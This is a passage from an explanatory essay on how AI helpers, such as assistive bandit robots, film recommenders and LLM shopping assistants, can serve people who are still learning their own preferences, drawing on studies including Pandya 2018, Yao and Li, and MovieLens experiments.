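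The win-stay-lose-shift learner gained most from the right robot. With its help, her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best learner achieved alone. Learners whose first five choices revealed more about the best option generally had lower regret when helped, with a correlation of −0.82.

In another version of the task, the robot either picked an option itself or let the learner choose. With a learner, it first tried various options so that she could form good estimates, then watched what she chose, then picked the option that seemed best. With an expert, it skipped the first stage. Nobody had programmed this sequence, which resembles the earlier strategy of exploring on the learner's behalf.

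### Doubts about the model, and a test with people

Chan later became more critical of this work. He still thinks that treating learners as experts is a mistake and that the proof about copying was the main contribution. But he worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and he regrets that the paper did not apply its ideas to data from real people. The robots also came from general-purpose training on simulated learners, which leaves open how to build a model of learning into a practical system, a problem he considers hard.

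The table of pairings supports the last criticism. A robot needs a reasonably accurate model of how someone learns, and the simulations only show what happens when the researchers supply one. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), the simulated learner has a more human weakness, a dislike of risk. The robot knows about it and can see what kind of outcome each choice brings. When the risky option was better, the average total reward rose from 82.0 to 84.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the safe option was better, it fell from 161.4 to 159.2, because the learner's bias had been leading her to the right choice.

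One experiment gives some idea of which conclusions carry over to people. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 52 people to play six slot machines for 30 rounds at a time. Everyone played once alone and once with each of four computer programs. In each round with a program, the player named the machine she wanted, saw the program's suggestion and then made her final choice.

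| Program | Its average regret when playing alone |
|---|---|
| UCB with a bonus that shrinks to zero by the last round | 22 |
| Ordinary UCB | 23 |
| Greedy, with 10 per cent random choices | 36 |
| Greedy, with 90 per cent random choices | 40 |

People playing alone had an average regret of 23. Only the first program reduced this, and the players it helped also did better than the program did alone. The program was only one point better than ordinary UCB when each played alone, but players had six points less regret with it than with ordinary UCB. As in the simulations, how well a player or program does alone is a poor guide to how well the pair will do.

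Players immediately switched to the suggested machine in only about 4 per cent of rounds, or roughly once per game, but the suggestions also affected what they chose later. Without help, people took an average of 5.4 rounds to try a machine that the best program would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when it made suggestions. Counting only the suggestions people accepted immediately would therefore underestimate the helper's influence.

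Pandya and colleagues also suggest that people do best with a program that explores as they do. They divided the players into 21 who explored widely and then settled on one or two machines, and 31 who kept exploring at about the same rate. In the first group, 57 per cent had their best game with the program whose bonus shrinks. In the second, 39 per cent did best with the mostly greedy program and 16 per cent with the one whose bonus shrinks. The evidence is weak because the researchers sorted the players by hand and a player's best score over a few short games depends heavily on luck.

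The experiment does not test the central claim about the fixed-expert assumption. The programs had access to every payout, so they did not have to infer anything from players' choices, and none of them treated the player as an expert. A direct test would hide the payouts from the programs and compare players whose helper allows for learning with players whose helper does not.

### Recommending films to someone who is still finding out

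Recommender systems face a similar problem on a large scale. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can create a vicious circle. If a service shows a viewer few documentaries, she learns little about them and may turn down one she would have loved. The service then recommends even fewer, which reinforces the hot stove effect.

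Some theoretical results suggest that a service can still find the best option, but more slowly. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) consider a service that sees only whether a user accepts or rejects each recommendation. The user keeps a range of plausible values for every option, and rejects an option only if its whole range lies below another option's.

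A rejection is more informative than an acceptance, but an early rejection may only reflect bad luck. The proposed method first collects acceptances by recommending each option until the user rejects it, then moving on to the next. Once the user has enough experience, the method permanently drops any option she rejects. With four options and a user who follows a standard rule, the method must collect 160 acceptances before her rejections can be trusted with 95 per cent confidence, and 1,600 for 99.5 per cent.

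A service that could see the rewards would need only a fixed number of extra rounds to cut its probability of error by a factor of ten. For the same improvement, a service that sees only acceptances and rejections needs about ten times as many rounds as before, and Yao and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. It needs more because it has to rely on the user's own confidence, which grows slowly, and cannot apply a stricter standard to the rewards themselves.

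In the 2022 paper, the service describes items by their features and offers two at a time. Its guarantee weakens as the user learns more slowly. If she learns about as fast as possible, four times as many rounds halve the bound on average regret, ignoring logarithmic factors. If her errors shrink much more slowly (0.4 on the paper's slowness scale of 0 to 0.5), halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. If her estimates never approach her true values, the service cannot become a no-regret learner either. The paper tests the method only on artificial data.

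Field evidence confirms that recommendations change what viewers expect to like. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month experiment with more than 1,000 users of the film site MovieLens. For each user, the researchers took the 750 films that the site rated most suitable and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group, only asked users what they expected of films in the second, and did neither with the third.

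Users watched 1.2 per cent of the films in the third group. Being asked about a film raised this by 0.2 percentage points, while the full treatment, including recommendations, raised it by 1.8 points. Drawing attention to a film therefore explains only a small part of the effect. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation also made them more certain and moved their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, reports that beliefs affected viewing most among less experienced users.

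Recommendations make a viewer's choices harder to interpret. If she watches a film because the site predicted that she would like it, her choice partly reflects the site's estimate. If the site counts that choice as independent evidence of her taste, its estimate will become too confident. The experiment shows that recommendations influence expectations and viewing, but not that they lead people to films they enjoy more.

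Researchers can study that question if they know what viewers expected beforehand. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) includes users' predicted ratings for films they had not seen, how certain they were of those predictions, and their ratings of films they had seen. It also records when users ignored a question, so researchers can check whether those who answered were unusual. These data let an observer measure some value estimates directly, much as Manski proposed.

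### Assistants and unformed preferences

An AI assistant can ask people what they want, but they may not know. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of situations in which they had to write an email, and asked which email they would rather have an AI system draft. Afterwards, the participants ranked urgency as the most important of four factors. But urgency had no overall effect on their 750 choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the email would take.

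Rules based on what people said predicted 57.7 per cent of their choices, compared with 58.9 per cent for a rule that weighted all four factors equally and 61.3 per cent for weights based on behaviour. These differences are small. People also ranked effort almost as high as urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06, so they did not misjudge themselves as badly as the paper's phrase "complete preference inversion" suggests. Still, the study shows that a person's explanation of her choices can be a worse guide than the choices themselves.

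Sometimes the person has no preference to report yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as the neckline and the material. Nobody could state a preference about all ten straight away. People stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after asking to see examples, and in 75 per cent after asking for an explanation. But the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so these figures do not show that people would have been happy with the sweater they described.

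They then built a shopping test with simulated users. Each user has a particular item in mind but knows only some of the features that matter. She can state some preferences when asked, but needs an example or an explanation before she can state others. After up to five exchanges, the assistant recommends five items and she picks one, judging only by the preferences she has formed.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it received a full description of what the user wanted, but only 27.6 per cent of the time with users who were still forming their preferences. Part of this drop occurred because the assistant started with less information. A comparison using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 comes closer to isolating the effect of unformed preferences. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time with users who could answer any direct question, but only 27.7 per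 cent of the time with users who also needed examples or explanations.

None of the five models usually explained technical features, and their examples often repeated what the user already knew. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. The models could therefore have done better with the same abilities. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact scores are dated.

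The simulated shopper is also a simpler learner than the diner. The item she has in mind fixes her preferences from the start, and one good example or explanation is enough to reveal each of them. She never buys a sweater, finds it uncomfortable and changes her mind. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may take longer to form and may change, which would make the assistant's job harder.

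Assistants can also be trained to help people work out what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) does this by rewarding a model for helping simulated users form their goals during a conversation. The paper reports that the trained model helped users discover what they wanted, left them more satisfied and took less of their time, and that these gains held with real people. This is closer to the missing test of Chan and colleagues' claim, because it compares assistants trained to help people form goals with assistants that were not. But a user's satisfaction with a conversation is only an early sign of how much she will like what she chose.
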